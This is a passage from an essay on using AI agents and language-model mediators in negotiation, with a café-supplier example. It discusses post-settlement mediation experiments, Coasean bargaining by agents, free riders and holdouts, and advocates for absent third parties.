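Most of the designs so far give Ana's agent several jobs at once: getting her a good price, treating Ben fairly and sparing the neighbours. Another option is to split the work. Ana's agent would work only for Ana and Ben's only for Ben, while a neutral mediator looked for terms that suit both of them and somebody else spoke for the neighbours. Ana could then confide in her agent without wondering whose side it was on. But people without a representative wouldn't count at all.

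### Improving a deal that both sides have signed

Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, proposed bringing in the mediator after the two sides have negotiated as usual and signed a deal. In a **post-settlement settlement**, the mediator talks to each side privately and proposes a better deal, which replaces the original only if both accept. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, reduces the idea to a question the parties can ask each other before they start carrying out the deal.

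Suppose Ana and Ben have just renewed their contract, which gives each a surplus of €200. The mediator learns from Ana that bread at 05:00 would be worth €600 a month to her, and from Ben that early payment would be worth €500 to him. It proposes both changes at the old price. Ana's surplus would rise to €650 and Ben's to €500, so both accept.

Telling the truth is less risky for Ana at this stage. Before the renewal, Ben could have used her €600 to demand a much higher price. Now he has to deliver at €2,000 whatever he learns. He can still turn down the new proposal, but then Ana would lose only the improvement.

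Some evidence for this comes from a 2020 experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, in which suppliers competed for a project and knew which location the buyer would like best. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, compared with 94% of winners afterward. If the location was also the cheapest for suppliers, mentioning it early let competition push down the price, while a supplier who waited until after winning could keep the saving.

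Disclosure still carries some risk. Ana could exaggerate what early payment costs her so that the mediator compensates her with a lower price, so the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved can apply to the additional gains too. Ben also learns from the "05:00" in the proposal that Ana wants early bread, and he can use this when the contract next comes up for renewal. If Ana's agent took nearly all of the joint surplus in the first round, Raiffa's method leaves Ben with that bad price as his starting point.

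### A language model as the mediator

Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko of Stanford tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the mediator. In the experiment, described in their December 2026 paper *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Everyone received $3, plus up to $3 more depending on how good the final deal was for them. Both people in a pair could earn the full bonus.

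Of the 344 participants, 319 reached a deal. Half of the experiment ended there. In the other half, the model interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It could read the deal and the negotiation but not the person's confidential instructions, so people decided how much to reveal. A second copy of the model then used both interviews to write a new deal, which took effect only if both people accepted it.

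Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs one person refused, and in one pair both did. People in the mediated group were also happier:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | No mediator | With mediator |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the deal | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The deal feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
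| The deal is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The perceived fairness is striking because the mediator did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. All of the mediator's proposals included terms besides the price, compared with only 12 of the 75 original deals.

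Yang and Nyarko take the acceptance rate as a sign that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. The rate shows that people thought the new deals were no worse for them, but people would also accept a harmless clause about paperwork. The experiment didn't measure the value of the added terms, so we don't know how much surplus they created. The participants with a mediator also knew in advance that an AI would look for "win-win improvements", and they got a personal interview that the others didn't. As the researchers acknowledge, the attention and the framing could explain part of the difference in satisfaction.

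The interviews are another reason for caution, because the model seems to have suggested many things that people didn't need. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other topic, but of the 105 people whose view was clear enough to classify, only 29 straightforwardly wanted it.

Even so, the acceptance rate is high compared with earlier attempts. Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell built a program that asked negotiators to score their preferences in numbers. In *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997), they report that 29 of 68 pairs using it reached an integrative deal, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email. But of the 14 pairs that reached the program's post-settlement stage with an inefficient deal, only six reopened it and three improved it. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, an analysis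 of 605 negotiations, found that only 20.8% of negotiators with an inefficient deal entered the post-settlement stage.

The older programs based their suggestions on scores that people had given before the talks, but people's preferences had often changed since then. The programs also took more work to use, because negotiators had to bargain with the other side again to get an improvement. The language model asks people after the deal what they want and writes the new terms itself, so they only have to accept or reject them. However, the success rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier studies counted deals that scored higher for the negotiators, while Yang and Nyarko counted proposals that people accepted.

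Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, did score the results, which look less impressive. In their experiment, 164 people played an online seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey. An AI always played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. The talks had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. They collapsed in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 58% with the human mediator and 54% without a mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

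The AI calmed the sellers somewhat, and it took 38% of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In disputes with more to gain from trade-offs, it also seemed to help the two sides reach a higher combined score than human mediators did, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Both kinds of mediator could see what each side had said it cared about, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would have confided in them.

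The jersey dispute also has absent parties. The buyer and seller can settle by taking down their reviews, which may suit both of them. But if the buyer's review was accurate, other shoppers lose a useful warning, and the scoring doesn't count that loss.

Ana and Ben's mediator can do the same kind of damage. Under the proposal that gave Ana 650 and Ben 500, a van also wakes the residents at 05:00. Ana and Ben would accept it and probably say afterwards that it was fair to both sides.

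A mediator that considered the residents could instead propose delivery at 08:00, payment after 10 days and a price of €1,675. The residents could sleep, and Ana and Ben would have reason to accept because each would gain €175 compared with the contract they had signed. But the mediator would be withholding a deal worth €400 more to the two people it was supposed to help. If they found out, they could agree to the dawn delivery themselves and would have little reason to trust the mediator again.

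### Letting the residents bargain

The residents could instead have agents of their own. These agents could make the deal that Coase's argument suggests, in which the residents pay Ana and Ben €450 a month to keep the van at 08:00. Coase added that if bargaining costs nothing, the van will come at 08:00 no matter who has the law on their side:

| With early payment in every case | Delivery | Ana and Ben | Residents |
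|---|---|---|---|
| Café may unload at dawn, no bargaining | 05:00 | 1,150 | −500 |
| Café may unload at dawn, residents pay €450 | 08:00 | 1,200 | −450 |
| Residents have a right to quiet | 08:00 | 750 | 0 |

If the residents have a right to quiet, Ana and Ben would have to pay them at least €500 for a delivery time worth only €400, so they don't. The van comes at the same time as it does when the residents pay, but the residents are €450 a month better off.

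Collecting the residents' money has always been the weak point of this scheme. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could make such deals routine. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent for a family whose child has asthma quotes diesel trucks a high price for using the family's street. A truck's agent instantly works out whether to pay the family and their neighbours or take another route. If a factory's owner wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name a single price.

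Other writers share the premise that bargaining will become cheap. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding people, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. Shahidi and colleagues also expect these costs to fall dramatically, but they build on Coase's 1937 paper on why firms exist and don't propose that outsiders bargain over harms. They warn that cheap agents can create new harms, for example when AI-written job applications flood an employer. They also describe a small working example of charging for such a harm, in which the internet company Cloudflare lets website owners bill AI agents for their visits, which add to the owners' traffic costs.

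It is unclear whether today's agents could handle negotiations like Krier's. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents did poorly on a bargaining task when the two sides were in different positions, as a café and its neighbours are. A simple mismatch between the agents' bargaining rules can also prevent a deal. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), one agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the other walks away after two.

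The residents' agents also have to find out about the dawn van before Ana and Ben sign. If the café has the right to unload at dawn, Ana may be happy to tell them, because they might pay her to stop. But once she knows that the residents will pay €450 to prevent a dawn delivery, she can profit by proposing one she doesn't want. This was hardly worth trying when bargaining took effort, but with agents she could do it every month.

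### Who starts with the right, and who can pay

Coase's result assumes that people value quiet equally whether they are buying or selling it, but often they don't. Suppose each household would pay €7 a month to keep the van away but would want €10 to put up with it. If the café has the right to unload at dawn, the residents can offer only €350, and the van comes. If the residents have a right to quiet, they demand €500, and the van stays away. The law then determines whether the van comes at dawn, as well as who would have to pay.

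Krier accepts that somebody has to choose the starting rights and would begin with existing law, leaving changes to democratic politics. AI agents also need those rights to be set. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a review of research on agents that learn as they go, reports that without property rights they may be unable to reach the best overall outcome because they ignore the harm they do to others. Suitable payments between agents can restore a version of Coase's result.

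Ability to pay matters too. Suppose the residents have to buy their quiet and half of the households can afford only €5 a month. Even if the others pay the full €10, the street can raise only €375, which is less than Ana and Ben need. The poorer residents lose as much sleep as anyone else, but their sleep counts for half as much in the bargaining. Giving them the right to quiet would help, although people who need cash may sell that right cheaply. Krier mentions a poor farmer who lets a factory pollute in exchange for urgently needed money.

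Krier suggests "agent vouchers" so that everyone can afford representation, much as public defenders represent people who can't pay a lawyer. This would fix unequal access to good negotiators, but poorer people would still have less money to bargain with. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would give every resident an equal vote. That is fairer to the poor, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. For example, 30 heavy sleepers could outvote 20 light sleepers on whether to allow noise at night.

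### Free riders and holdouts

A household that claims the noise doesn't bother it can refuse to contribute and still enjoy the quiet its neighbours pay for. The plan can work with at most ten such **free riders**, because the other 40 households would then each have to pay the full €10 to reach €400. An agent representing only one household might well advise it to refuse, and if all 50 agents do this, there is no money to offer Ana and Ben.

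*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a similar problem among companies that replace workers with AI. In its model, a company keeps all of the wages it saves, but laid-off workers spend less, and most of that loss falls on other companies. Each company therefore gains by automating more than is good for the group, whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement to automate less would fail even if it cost nothing to negotiate, and the paper concludes that only a tax on automation would fully solve the problem.

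The residents can do better by signing a binding contract under which nobody pays unless all 50 households do. A household can then no longer refuse to pay and still get the quiet. But the contract lets any household block the deal, so one may demand a reward for signing.

Such **holdouts** are especially a problem if the residents have a right to quiet and the dawn delivery is worth having. Suppose the delivery would bring Ana and Ben €700 a month instead of €400. They could pay each household €12, or €600 in total, and everyone would gain. But if Ana needs every household's consent, the last one to sign can ask for €100. She can afford to pay that much to one household, but not to several.

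Krier proposes that residents form a bargaining club. Each household privately enters the lowest payment it would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. According to Krier, this removes the reason to exaggerate, because a high figure can prevent a deal but can't increase anyone's payment.

That is true only if nobody's answer affects the payment. If the software pays everyone the highest amount that any household asked for, a household that enters €13 instead of its true €10 raises every payment by €3, including its own. The club could avoid this by fixing the payment at €12 in advance. But then a family that needs €20 because it has a newborn would block the deal, even though Ana could pay that family €20 and everyone else €12 for only €608.

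Krier would also charge people who keep naming extreme prices a regular fee based on what they claim. This discourages bluffing, but the family with the newborn would have to pay more because it really needs the quiet.

### People who can't instruct an agent

In Krier's street example, the truck responds to the child with asthma because the child's parent has an agent. A child whose parents forget to mention the asthma, or would rather have the money, gets no protection. Krier's essay doesn't discuss future generations, who can't pay or refuse anything.

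An agent can represent someone who is busy or asleep. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview people about their views and then take part in discussions while those people are away. Users can check what their agent has done and correct it at any time. A resident who works nights could use a similar platform, but an agent can't interview next year's tenants or a child who hasn't been born.

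A program can still guess what such people might say. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested one at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. The program used the discussion to invent three absent people whom the decisions might affect, such as the owner of a nearby small business or a maintenance worker. It then listed what each might object to and what the students had overlooked.

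The students strongly agreed that the program got them talking about missing perspectives, and they put some of the questions it inspired about small businesses on their list for an expert panel. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but this may have come from other discussions they had that day. One student worried that invented people could become a poor substitute for inviting real ones. Language models tend to describe the views of minorities less accurately and can caricature them.

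Even a crude version could help Ana and Ben. The students in Zhang and colleagues' experiments neglected outsiders even when they could have helped them without giving anything up, and Ana's agent may not know that anyone lives next door. A program that asks who will hear the van would fix that, though Ana and Ben can ignore the question. The program doesn't need to imitate a neighbour convincingly, and a plain question is less likely than a fictional neighbour to make Ana think she has heard from the residents.

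### Guardians and public advocates

Courts have long dealt with people who can't speak for themselves. In a lawsuit that affects a child, an American court can appoint a **guardian ad litem**, who represents the child's interests in that one case and may disagree with the parents. The guardian can usually meet the child, and a judge can replace a guardian who does a bad job.

A public advocate represents a large group whose members each have too little at stake to hire anyone. Many American states have an office that argues for households when an electricity company asks regulators for higher prices. This model suits the residents better than a guardian would, because they are adults who can explain what they want but are unlikely to hire a lawyer over €10 a month. It also avoids free riding if taxes or a compulsory fee pay for the office.

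But the advocate has to decide what the group wants, and its members may disagree. Some of the café's neighbours may get up at five and welcome fresh bread. The advocate can ask them, but it can't ask future generations. It has to guess, for instance, whether they would rather inherit a richer city or a quieter one, and nobody will be able to correct it if it is wrong.

Another problem is how much power the advocate should have. A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner for future generations. Public bodies need a good reason to disregard the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't block their decisions. Israel's parliament set up a similar office in 2001 and left it vacant after 2006, and the people it was meant to protect couldn't object.

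An advocate who can block deals has more influence but may misuse it. If Ana and Ben offered €400 a month for permission to unload at dawn, an advocate for the residents should refuse, since the residents would lose €500. But an advocate who wanted to avoid a fight, or who could spend the money on something else, might accept.

A human advocate would also cost far more than the €500 a month at stake in one bread contract. An AI advocate could cover a whole district. It could interview each household for a few minutes, check proposed delivery times and object when the harm looked too large. But it would need access to contracts that Ana and Ben may reasonably want to keep private, and residents might not trust it if the company that ran it also sold Ana her agent. Because early deliveries are predictable, the advocate could avoid most of these problems by asking the city for one rule on delivery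 hours.
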